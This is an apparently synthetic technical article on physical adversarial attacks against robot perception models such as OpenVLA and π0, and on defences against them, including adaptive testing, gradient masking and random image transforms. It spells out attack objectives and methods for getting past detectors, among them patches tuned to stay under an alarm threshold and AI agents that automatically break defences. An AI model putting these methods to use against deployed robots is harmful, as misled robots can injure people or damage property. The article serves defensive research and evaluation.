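# Defending robots against physical attacks on their perception: input randomisation, agreement between views and sensors, and adversarial training

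## How a patch or an altered object misleads a robot

A physical adversarial attack is a change to a scene, or to what a sensor receives, designed to make a perception model err. It can be a printed sticker, a repainted object or a beam of light. Much of the early research dealt with image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, so the immediate harm was a wrong label, whereas on a robot it is a wrong movement. Robot arms, drones and self-driving vehicles all depend on cameras to some degree. Some recent work concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements, usually of a robot arm.

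Engineers defend robots against physical attacks on their perception by altering or randomising the camera image, taking a vote among the model's predictions on noisy or masked copies of it, comparing views and sensors with each other, or training the model on attacked images. Each defence depends on assumptions about what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows, so this section describes the attacks first.

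### From a camera frame to a movement

A robot policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into the robot's next actions. OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model (VLA), is a convenient example because the main attack studies all use it. *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes a model with about 7 billion parameters that learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations. The model has a visual encoder, a small network called a projector, and a language model, Llama 2.

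Suppose the instruction is to put an eggplant into a pot. The encoder divides a camera frame into small tiles and produces 256 embeddings, one for each tile (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). Each embedding is a list of numbers that summarises what its part of the picture contains. The projector converts the embeddings into the format the language model uses to represent words, and the language model then processes the picture and instruction as a single sequence. It outputs seven numbers: three shift the gripper (the arm's hand), three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. Because a language model can only output tokens from a fixed vocabulary, OpenVLA splits the range of each number into 256 bins and assigns each bin a token. The arm makes the movement, the camera takes a new frame, and the cycle repeats.

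*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization* (2025) notes that OpenVLA receives a single image and the instruction at each step. It has no memory of earlier frames, so a patch that stays in view can affect every movement, and the model cannot compare the current frame with an earlier, clean one. OpenVLA-OFT, a later, refined version, can also use a camera on the robot's wrist and proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own joint positions. π0 and π0.5, which also appear in the attack studies, generate continuous movements instead of tokens.

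### Why an early error can grow

Each movement a robot makes affects what its camera records next, so misreading one image can change the images that follow, unlike a classifier's error on a single photograph. A rollout, one complete attempt at a task, can run to hundreds of steps.

Small errors do not always build up into large ones. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, point out that pushing a prediction into the neighbouring bin makes almost no practical difference. Even if one of the seven numbers were off by one bin, in the same direction, for 200 steps running, the errors would add up to only 200/256 of the range of a single command. A policy that still reads the scene correctly can also steer the gripper back when it goes off course.

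Errors do damage when they are large, persist, or come at a bad moment. The worst moment is usually the grasp, because if the gripper closes beside an eggplant instead of around it, it stays empty through every later movement. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) exploits this in its attack by giving more weight to the frames where the scene changes abruptly. In one sample trajectory, the grasp received a weight of 0.90, against 0.20 at the start and at the final put-down. Once the arm is misplaced, the camera images may also show situations that the demonstrations never covered. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes the same pattern across robots generally, in which a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning and then to unsafe plans and actions.

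### Small changes everywhere, or any change in one place

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. In the classical definition the altered image $x'$ must stay close to the original $x$. One common way to write this is

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon ,$$

which lets every pixel in the picture change, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 2/255$, two brightness steps out of 255, people can't see the difference. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way at all, a targeted one only if the model gives the particular wrong output that the attacker chose.

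An adversarial patch obeys a different constraint. Let $m$ be a mask with the value 1 inside one region of the image and 0 elsewhere, let $\delta$ be the pattern, and let $\odot$ stand for multiplication pixel by pixel. Then

$$x' = (1 - m)\odot x + m \odot \delta , \qquad \delta \text{ arbitrary within } [0,1].$$

The attacker can use any colours inside the patch but cannot change the rest of the image. The patch's area is limited and can be small. VLA studies commonly use a square of 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, about 5% of the picture.

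A patch is a more realistic threat to a robot than a small change to every pixel. An attacker needs only access to the room to place a sticker, but needs access to the image data to shift every pixel by two brightness steps, because nobody can repaint an entire background that finely and a camera may not register such faint changes anyway. A defence guaranteed to withstand small changes across the whole image is guaranteed to withstand a patch only if the patch also changes its pixels slightly. However, a patch leaves about 95% of the pixels untouched, and several defences rely on this.

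An altered object falls between the two. It changes the image only where the object is visible, but that region moves, turns and grows as the gripper approaches, and it lies on the object that the policy has to find. Chen and colleagues also limited how much the colours could change, and failure rates still rose sharply with a limit as tight as 16/255.

### Surviving a change of angle, distance and light

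A pattern that fools a model in one image often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by making the movement part of the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*} \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big)\big] < \varepsilon .$$

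Here $t$ is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of distance, dimmer light or camera noise, drawn from the collection $T$. $P(y^{*} \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label $y^{*}$ after the transformation. The attacker looks for the altered object $x'$ that makes this probability highest on average over the transformations, with only a small average visual difference from the original, as measured by $d$.

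Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger alteration. The formula also does not guarantee that the alteration will work under conditions outside $T$. But $T$ can contain any random step between the object and the model, including one that a defender adds on purpose, which is important for randomised defences.

To test the method on real objects, researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make a standard classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times, and recognised a turtle twice. A printed baseball meant to pass for an espresso was less reliable, and was labelled an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs.

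In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) also averaged over random variations, but did not require the pattern to be subtle. They optimised one pattern over random background images as well as random positions, sizes and rotations, so the attacker need not know the scene in advance. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence once the printed sticker was placed beside the banana.

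Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the idea to road signs. They confined the change to the surface of the sign, penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce, and averaged over real photographs as well as computed transformations. A few black and white stickers on a stop sign made the classifier give their chosen wrong label in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. They had trained the classifiers themselves and gave them images with the sign already cropped out of the picture. The experiments left out the separate task of finding the sign in a street scene, so they don't show that the stickers would fool a car.

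### How researchers count failures

Most VLA attack studies run in LIBERO, a simulated set of robot-arm tasks in four suites of ten. The Spatial, Object and Goal suites contain shorter tasks, and Long contains tasks with many steps. Wang and colleagues ran each task 50 times, or 500 rollouts per suite, and counted a rollout as failed if the robot ran out of steps. The basic measure is the success rate or the failure rate, and clean success is the success rate with no attack. Careful researchers also test a patch of random noise, because any odd square in the picture may distract a policy a little. On OpenVLA, Wang and colleagues measured average failure rates of 23.5% with no patch and 28.3% with random noise.

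In addition to failure rates, Wang and colleagues measured the error in each movement as a share of the largest error possible at that step. They added this measure because failure rates do not reflect the severity of an error, since a gripper that stops short and one that swings across the table both count as one failure.

The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the benchmark. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to push the output in a given direction. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the pattern on one model or task and uses it on another.

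### What the attacks on VLAs optimise

The most direct approach goes for the movement itself. The untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) of Wang and colleagues takes each number in the action and asks which end of its permitted range lies farther from the correct value. Call that end $y^{i}_{\text{adv}}$. The patch then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i \big(y^{i}_{\text{soft}} - y^{i}_{\text{adv}}\big)^2 ,$$

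where $y^{i}_{\text{soft}}$ is the average of the bin values, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives them. Put plainly, the patch pulls every movement towards the most wrong one available. Average failure on OpenVLA reached 100%.

That figure slightly overstates UADA's advantage, because a cruder patch that only pushed the model away from the correct bin also caused failure in more than 99% of rollouts. UADA did cause larger errors, and it did better in a harder test where Wang and colleagues optimised the patch on real-world recordings and the general OpenVLA model, then tried it on the LIBERO versions. UADA still caused 100% failure in that test, against 78.8% for the cruder patch. They also tried a targeted version that forces chosen numbers to zero. Suppressing one direction of travel made nearly every task fail, while suppressing one of the rotations caused only 67.6% failure,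 probably because many tasks don't need it.

UADA needs the whole model. The embedding disruption patch attack (EDPA) of Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, needs only the encoders, the parts that turn the image and the instruction into embeddings. It ignores movements altogether. One part of its objective measures how far the patch disturbs the match between picture and words:

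$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i, w_j) - \cos(p'_i, w_j)\big| .$$

Here $p_i$ and $p'_i$ are the embeddings of image tile $i$ without and with the patch, $w_j$ is the embedding of word $j$ in the instruction, and the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are in direction. Xu and colleagues gave four times the weight to the other part, which pushes the embeddings of the patched tiles away from their clean versions. With the patch in place, the model's attention shifted from the arm and the objects to the patch.

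Wang's and Xu's groups both noticed that many of these patches resemble pieces of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoder has overfitted to the appearance of the arm, which fills much of nearly every training image. This is plausible, and it would also fit the greater resistance of π0, whose training included wrist-camera images from the start. But the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm the explanation.

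*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes UPA-RFAS, an attack that requires no access to the target model. It optimises a patch on one OpenVLA model and relies on similarities between the internal features of different VLAs; a linear map from one model's features to another's explained about 65% of the variation. The patch is optimised to shift those features, draw the attention of the instruction's words onto itself, and move its own embedding towards common action phrases such as "pick up" and away from the instruction. During optimisation, a second, invisible perturbation works against the patch, so that the patch keeps only effects robust enough to survive it.

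Tex3D, the attack of Chen and colleagues, changes the surface of the object the robot handles. It optimises the texture to maximise the distance between the model's movement and the one it would make with the normal object, averaged over several viewpoints and over the rollout, with extra weight on moments like the grasp. On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA failed in 15.6% of rollouts with the normal objects, at most 24.4% when they were recoloured green, red, yellow or blue, and 95.8% with the optimised texture.

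The table gives average failure rates in LIBERO, first without and then with the attack. All the robots were undefended.

| Attack | What the attacker has | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA, Wang and colleagues | The whole model, or a sibling of it | 23.5% → 100% | – | – |
| EDPA, Xu and colleagues | The target's encoders | 25.3% → 100% | 2.8% → 64.8% | 14.7% → 46.1% |
| UPA-RFAS, Lu and colleagues | An OpenVLA model only | 23.5% → 99.5% | 3.0% → 56.5% | 8.0% → 14.0% |
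| Tex3D, untargeted, Chen and colleagues | The whole model | 24.1% → 88.1% | 4.7% → 76.0% | 4.6% → 71.8% |

The table's figures are best compared within rows, because the studies clearly did not test identical set-ups. The clean failure rate of π0 alone ranges from 4.6% to 14.7%, and on the Long suite from 7.2% to 40.8%. The EDPA figures for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also may not be physically reproducible, because Xu and colleagues inserted a separate patch into each camera's image without checking that one real object could produce both.

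Attacks transfer well between closely related models but unevenly to less similar ones. When Lu and colleagues tried their patch on a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites together, success fell from 98.25% to 5.75%. On π0, which has a different architecture and training data, the same approach reduced success only from 92% to 86%. Textures seem to transfer better between such different models. Those that Chen and colleagues optimised on OpenVLA made π0 fail in 34.5% to 44.1% of rollouts, depending on the suite. Perhaps a policy can learn to ignore a patch at the edge of the table but needs visual information about the object it is picking up. Nobody has compared the two attacks under the same conditions.

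### From simulation to real arms

In the studies by Wang's and Lu's groups, the table columns headed "physical" contain results from tests in simulation. The label means only that the attacker optimised the patch on real-world recordings.

Few trials have used real arms. Wang and colleagues placed a UADA patch in front of a UR10e industrial arm and report an attack success rate of just over 43% in 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects. The uncertainty with 100 trials is about ten percentage points either way, so the fall from 100% in simulation is far too large to be chance. Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each, and the robot failed every time with the patch in place. This shows that the attack can work, but nine runs are too few to estimate how often. Lu and colleagues attribute the general gap between simulated and physical results to clutter, blur and distorted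 perspective in real images. Path smoothing and mechanical slack in the arm can also absorb part of a wrong command.

Tex3D reports the highest failure rates measured on a real arm. Chen and colleagues 3D-printed ordinary and adversarial versions of objects for a Franka arm with a single camera, and repeated each task 100 times. The adversarial objects caused failure in about 67% of attempts, and shifting their position made little difference. A flat patch caused failure in 41% to 51% of attempts, and a flat patch optimised with EOT, which averages over transformations, in 50% to 57%. In simulation, changing the camera angle cut the flat patch's failure rate from 100% to 67.4%, while the textured object's rate stayed above 80%. Averaging over transformations gives a flat patch limited help because the patch must still lie where the camera can see it clearly, whereas a pattern wrapped around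 the object stays visible as the object turns.

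## What it means to test a defence against an adaptive attacker

The attacks in the previous section targeted undefended robots. When a robot has a defence, the result of an attack depends on whether the attacker has taken that defence into account. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and optimises the attack against the model and the defence together. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the attacker starts after the defender has fixed every detail, so any later change to the defence calls for a new attack.

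Suppose the defence is a processing step $D$ between the camera and the policy $\pi$. Let $x_\delta$ be a camera image with the patch $\delta$ in view, and let $L$ measure the harm, for example the error in the movement. An attacker who ignores the defence solves the problem on the left, and an adaptive attacker solves the one on the right:

$$\max_\delta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\pi(x_\delta))\big] \qquad\qquad \max_\delta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\pi(D(x_\delta)))\big]$$

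White-box access does not make an attack adaptive, because an attacker who has every weight of the policy can still optimise the attack without accounting for the defence. An attacker can also adapt without the weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) describes an attacker who sends training images to a defended classifier, trains a copy on its answers, and then optimises the attack against the copy.

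When testing a defence, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner would give the attacker at least the model's architecture, the training algorithm and permission to query the model. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker knows how it makes them but not what the next one will be. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time, because a defence is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

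### Why a ready-made patch shows little

A ready-made patch was optimised against the undefended model. If it stops working once the defence is in place, that rules out only one of the very many patterns an attacker could use.

*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) measures the difference for a model that interprets infrared images. The patch succeeded 94.33% of the time against the undefended model, and 15.33% of the time after the researchers trained the model on attacked images. When they re-optimised the patch against the retrained model, its success rate rose to 78.00%, which erased about four-fifths of the apparent benefit.

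Some recent VLA defences have been tested only against attacks that were not adapted to them. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, look for image regions that draw a suspiciously large share of the model's attention, then blur them or fill them in. This defence raised OpenVLA's success rate against UADA patches from 0% to 52.92%, but the patches came from attacks on the undefended model. An adaptive attacker could optimise a patch with a penalty on the attention it attracts, and Zhu and colleagues report no test of such a patch. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, use a detector and, whenever it fires, damp an internal signal that accompanies a patch. Horiba and colleagues tested this defence with one UADA patch per model and left unseen attacks to future work.

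Testing with ready-made patches can still rule out a defence that fails even against them, and it is a reasonable model of an attacker who downloads a patch and knows nothing about the target. An operator who expects somebody to study the robot needs to test the defence against an adaptive attacker.

### Recovering a usable gradient

Most attacks follow gradients, so a defence can appear to work because it has spoiled the gradient. Attackers have two standard remedies.

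If the defence is random, a gradient from a single run reflects that run's random choices as much as the model. The attacker can average over many runs, in the same way that EOT averages over camera angles:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x)) .$$

Here $f_r$ is the defended model with random choices $r$, and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are independent draws. The noise in the average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so averaging 100 draws reduces it to a tenth of the noise in a single draw. The attacker only has to find an input that works for most draws, so there is no need to predict the next one.

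Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of a classifier each time it runs. Its designers had tested it with an attack that took a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at every step and fixing a numerical fault in the gradient calculation reduced accuracy to 0% for changes of at most 8/255 per pixel.

A different problem arises when the defence contains a step with no useful gradient. For example, a step might round each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth. Brightnesses of 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so the computed gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the pixel. But the attacker can still change the output by raising the brightness past 0.45, where it rounds to 0.5.

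Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets round this. The attacker runs the real defence when computing the model's output, but puts a smooth stand-in in its place when computing the gradient. For a defence $g$ that leaves the image looking much the same, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the simplest stand-in is to pretend that $g$ does nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})} .$$

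The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes works much worse, or not at all, because the attacker is then optimising against the stand-in instead of the real defence.

Thermometer encoding shows how large the effect can be. This defence turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers measured 50% accuracy under an attack they had built for it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced that to 0% with BPDA. The designers had also reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. BPDA cut this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. The designers had trained the combined model against their own weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger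 one.

### Trading harm against detection

Some defences raise an alarm instead of altering the image. The attacker then wants a patch that does harm without setting off the alarm, and can maximise

$$J(\delta) = E(\delta) - \lambda\, S(\delta) ,$$

where $E$ is the action error, $S$ is the detector's alarm score and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. Suppose the alarm sounds above a score of 0.5 and only three patches are possible. The numbers below are invented, and bold marks the patch with the highest $J$ for each $\lambda$.

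| Patch | Action error | Alarm score | $J$ at λ = 0.5 | $J$ at λ = 0.8 | $J$ at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | **0.35** | 0.08 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.28 | **0.14** | −0.40 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | **−0.05** |

The attacker picks A when λ is 0.5, which does the most damage but is detected, and C when λ is 2, which is not detected but barely disturbs the robot. The attacker picks B, which stays below the threshold and still causes a large error, only when λ is between about 0.67 and 1. A researcher who tried only 0.5 and 2 would wrongly conclude that the defence works.

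Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, tested a VLA defence against an adaptive attacker. Their detector compares the arm's position according to the joint sensors with its position according to the model's visual features. They added the detector's score to the UADA attack objective and varied its weight, λ. At small values of λ the attack stayed effective but detectable, while large values hid the patch from the detector but left it about as harmful as random noise. This is much stronger evidence than a test against a ready-made patch, although it covers only OpenVLA on the Spatial suite.

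A weighted sum can also miss good attacks. If patch B had an action error of 0.40 instead of 0.50, no value of λ would select it, even though it would still evade the alarm and do more than twice the harm of C. To find it, the attacker would have to maximise the error directly while keeping the score below 0.5. An attacker could also choose another target. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that a patch might mislead the model about the object it should pick up but leave its view of the arm intact, and their detector would then miss the attack.

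### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a defence makes attacks hard to find by gradient without removing them. The harmful inputs still exist, and an attacker who searches in another way, or repairs the gradient, can reach them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list several symptoms:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attacker without the weights does better than one who has them.
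- Random guessing finds harmful inputs where the gradient finds none.
- Success does not rise when the attacker may change the image more, or stays below 100% when the attacker may change it without limit.

Each symptom points to a faulty search, because extra information, steps or freedom should never make the best available attack weaker. The second symptom deserves to be taken seriously because when Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences using only attackers without access to the weights, seven improved security by less than 25% over an undefended model.

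Even a fairly careful evaluation can miss gradient masking. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence for image classifiers, combines predictions from noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and from several layers of the network. It did well against AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) plotted how the model's error changed as an image was altered slightly, and found a surface full of spikes, on which a gradient search gets stuck. The randomness caused many of the spikes, and the unusual rule for combining predictions made the search harder still.

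They replaced that rule with a plain average, optimised the attack on the simplified model, and applied the result to the real one. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62% under AutoAttack. A longer standard attack lowered it to 54%, attacking through the simplified model to 33%, averaging over the randomness to 28%, and using more steps with a different objective to 11%. An earlier version of the evaluation had a bug, found by the defence's designer, that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

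### Two re-evaluations

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand white-box attackers, but none had a mathematical proof of this. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. They could not show that the other two, which both trained the model on attacked images, were less robust than claimed.

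The problem persisted after researchers started to test adaptively. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defence papers with an adaptive test grew from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then took thirteen recent defences, most of which had such a test, and circumvented all of them with known techniques. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

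Designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others maximised a quantity that did not track success, so even a perfect search would have failed. The same mistake is easy to make in robotics, because a large average error in a robot's movements does not necessarily mean that it fails its task. Tramèr and colleagues often succeeded against detectors with a different objective, altering an image until its internal features matched those of an ordinary image from another class, so that the detector had little basis for flagging it.

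*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a cycle of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them. It names adversarial training and randomised smoothing as the approaches that have held up, both with serious limits.

### When software writes the attack

Tramèr and colleagues also argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own analysis. But a year later, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) built a program that assembles attacks from reusable parts. It matched or beat AutoAttack across 24 defences, and for ten of them it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples.

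Language models can now do much of the analysis. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of image-classifier defences and asked for programs that break them. A defence counted as broken if accuracy fell to less than half its normal level. Several agents together broke 37% of the defences taken from real research code and 87% of those rewritten as teaching exercises. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real ones.

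The defences that survived were not necessarily robust. In an earlier version of the study, the best agent broke 11 of 51 real defences. Carlini and colleagues found that it got only 31 of the 51 running in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete software library. Untidy code is only a temporary obstacle to an attacker, and these results come from 2025 models, so they are best read as a lower bound on how many of the defences can be broken.

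An attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. The cheapest model broke roughly one real defence in eight, so each success cost about $4 for work that used to require a specialist. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since moved beyond known attacks, writing new algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods against language models. It argues that any defence should at least be tested against this kind of automated search.

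This help removes only part of the work of attacking a robot. An attacker can check an attack on a classifier with a set of still images, but needs many rollouts to check a patch on a VLA and still has to get a printed object in front of the camera. Expertise was a large part of what an attack required, though, and a defender can no longer count on attackers lacking it. Defenders can get the same help, so they have less excuse for skipping the adaptive test.

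### Questions to ask of a reported result

- **Did anyone re-optimise the patch against the finished defence?** If not, the result applies to attackers who don't know about the defence. If so, it matters how many objectives and values of λ the researchers tried.
- **What did the attacker know?** The answer should cover the policy's weights, every processing step, the detector's score and threshold, and how the defence makes its random choices.
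- **Did the researchers measure full rollouts?** Spotting a patch in single frames does not show that the robot finishes its task. Zhu and colleagues did run full rollouts, though with ready-made patches.
- **Was there a real robot, and did it face the adaptive attack?** Wang, Xu and Li raised a real arm's success from 5 to 16 out of 20 attempts under attack, but with a standard patch. They ran their adaptive attacks only in simulation.

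## Blurring, compressing and randomly transforming the camera image

One of the simplest defences is to alter every camera frame before the robot policy receives it. An operator can compress the frame, blur it, resize it by a random amount, or apply several random changes in a row. The operator doesn't need to retrain the policy or locate the adversarial patch.

The case for this defence rests on three assumptions:

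- The attacker's pattern is more fragile than the scene, so a change that spoils the pattern leaves the cup and the table recognisable.
- The attacker cannot prepare for a change that is random.
- The robot can still do its task on altered images.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and the tests on VLAs are few and recent.

### What the transformations do to an image

JPEG compression cuts an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples. It then rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a step size. The steps are generally larger for fine ripples, and they grow as the quality setting falls. With a step of 40, a ripple of strength 15 becomes 0 and disappears, while one of strength 130 only drops to 120. Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks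 for Object Detection*, gives the usual reason for using JPEG against patches, which is that compression keeps the important details and corrupts noisy regions. The arithmetic suggests that this defence is limited, because an attacker who can print any colours can also print ripples strong enough to survive compression.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Neighbouring light and dark dots merge into grey, while large shapes lose only their sharp edges.

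Random resizing and padding scales the image by a random factor and places it at a random position inside a blank border. The attacker's pattern then reaches the network at a size and position the attacker did not choose. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) adds that the randomness makes the gradient harder to compute. This defence came second in a 2017 competition, but its designers had not tested it against attackers who knew about it.

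The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), from 2019, goes further. It draws several transformations from a pool of about 30, including noise, blur, colour changes, cropping and JPEG compression, and applies them in random order with random strengths. A classifier can do this to several copies of the image and average its predictions:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\sigma(f(t(x;\theta)))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\big(f(t(x;\theta_i))\big) .$$

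Here $t(x;\theta)$ is the image after the random changes $\theta$, $f$ gives the network's raw score for each class, and $\sigma$ turns the scores into probabilities. The classifier picks the class with the highest average probability. The original BaRT took a majority vote instead, which works slightly less well. If the only random change is added noise, the vote can come with a proof of robustness, which the next section explains.

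Averaging the movements predicted from randomly transformed copies of the camera image is less suitable for a robot. If half the copies lead the gripper to the left of a cup and half to the right, the average movement goes into the cup.

### Why attack patterns can be fragile

If an attacker ignores the defence, transforming the image often disrupts the attacker's pattern more than the scene. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, attacked classifiers until their accuracy fell to 0%, then applied compression, coarser colours or random noise to the attacked images. Accuracy recovered to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, compared with 93.56% and 76.13% on clean images. The recovery depended on how much the transformation changed the image overall and hardly at all on which kind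 was used. The best amount of change was nearly the same for all of them.

They explain the recovery by how steeply the network's output changes around an image. If a transformation changes the image $x$ by a small amount $\eta$, the confidence $f$ in one class changes by roughly

$$f(x+\eta) - f(x) \;\approx\; \eta^{\top}\nabla f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^{\top}\nabla^2 f(x)\,\eta .$$

For some attacks, both the slope $\nabla f$ and the curvature $\nabla^2 f$ were larger around attacked images than around natural ones. The same small change is then more likely to alter the wrong label of an attacked image than the correct label of a natural one.

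But the attacks in this experiment were designed to find the smallest change that would fool the classifier, so they stopped just past the point where the label flips, which left them fragile. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that the defence fails against a larger alteration, even one that people still can't see, because the defender would have to damage the image badly to overcome it. An attacker using a patch can change the image even more, since a patch can contain any colours and doesn't have to be invisible.

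*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) found that transforming the image also showed early promise as a defence in segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. The paper measured the overlap between the predicted and correct regions, where 100 is perfect. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 8/255 reduced the overlap to 15.5. Random JPEG compression of the attacked images raised it to 47.7, and random blur raised it to 43.5.

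JPEG compression helped against attacks, but so did blur, colour noise and conversion to grey. Arnab and colleagues therefore doubted some researchers' claim that JPEG has a special ability to turn attacked images back into natural-looking ones. They argue that a network responds differently when the image changes, so a pattern optimised for one version of the image is poorly suited to another. For example, a pattern optimised on half-size images cut the network's score to 18% of normal at half size but had no effect at full size.

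An attacker can also use this explanation. When Arnab and colleagues optimised a pattern on three image sizes at once, it cut the score to between 17% and 20% of normal at each size. They then let the attacker average gradients over ten random draws of the defence, and treat JPEG compression as leaving the image unchanged when computing them. The overlap fell to 19.7 with JPEG and 18.4 with blur, only slightly better than the 15.5 with no defence. Colour noise and conversion to grey gave negligible protection.

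### Averaging over the random changes

An attacker who averages over the random draws can defeat many randomised defences. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that adaptive attacks defeated three of them, including one that crops and rescales the image. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that making randomised defences deterministic did not reduce their robustness, so any protection they gave had not come from the randomness.

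BaRT seemed for a while to be an exception. Its designers reported 24 times the accuracy of adversarial training under attack, and they had tested it with BPDA, the standard way to attack through steps without a usable gradient. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. Accuracy was 88.1% without an attack and 52.3% under the designers' kind of attack. It fell to 25.2% under an attack that used the exact gradient for every transformation that has one and approximated the gradient only for the rest.

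The original attack used small neural networks trained to imitate each transformation, and some of the imitations were poor. Each output pixel of such a network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away. Cropping can move a pixel much further than that in an image 224 pixels wide, so more training could not have taught the networks to imitate it accurately. BaRT also applies its transformations in sequence, so one bad imitation can spoil the gradient for the whole sequence. Treating every transformation as if it left the image unchanged worked better than the trained imitations and cut accuracy to 36.5%.

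This left open whether a better choice of transformations would withstand attack. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore built the strongest random defence they could, using an optimisation program to tune how often and how strongly to apply each of 33 transformations, all with usable gradients. On Imagenette, the defence had 89.0% accuracy on clean images, 70.8% under the standard EOT attack and 6.3% under their improved attack. The gap between the attacks was much smaller on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, where accuracy was 33.8% under the standard attack and 29.9% under the improved one.

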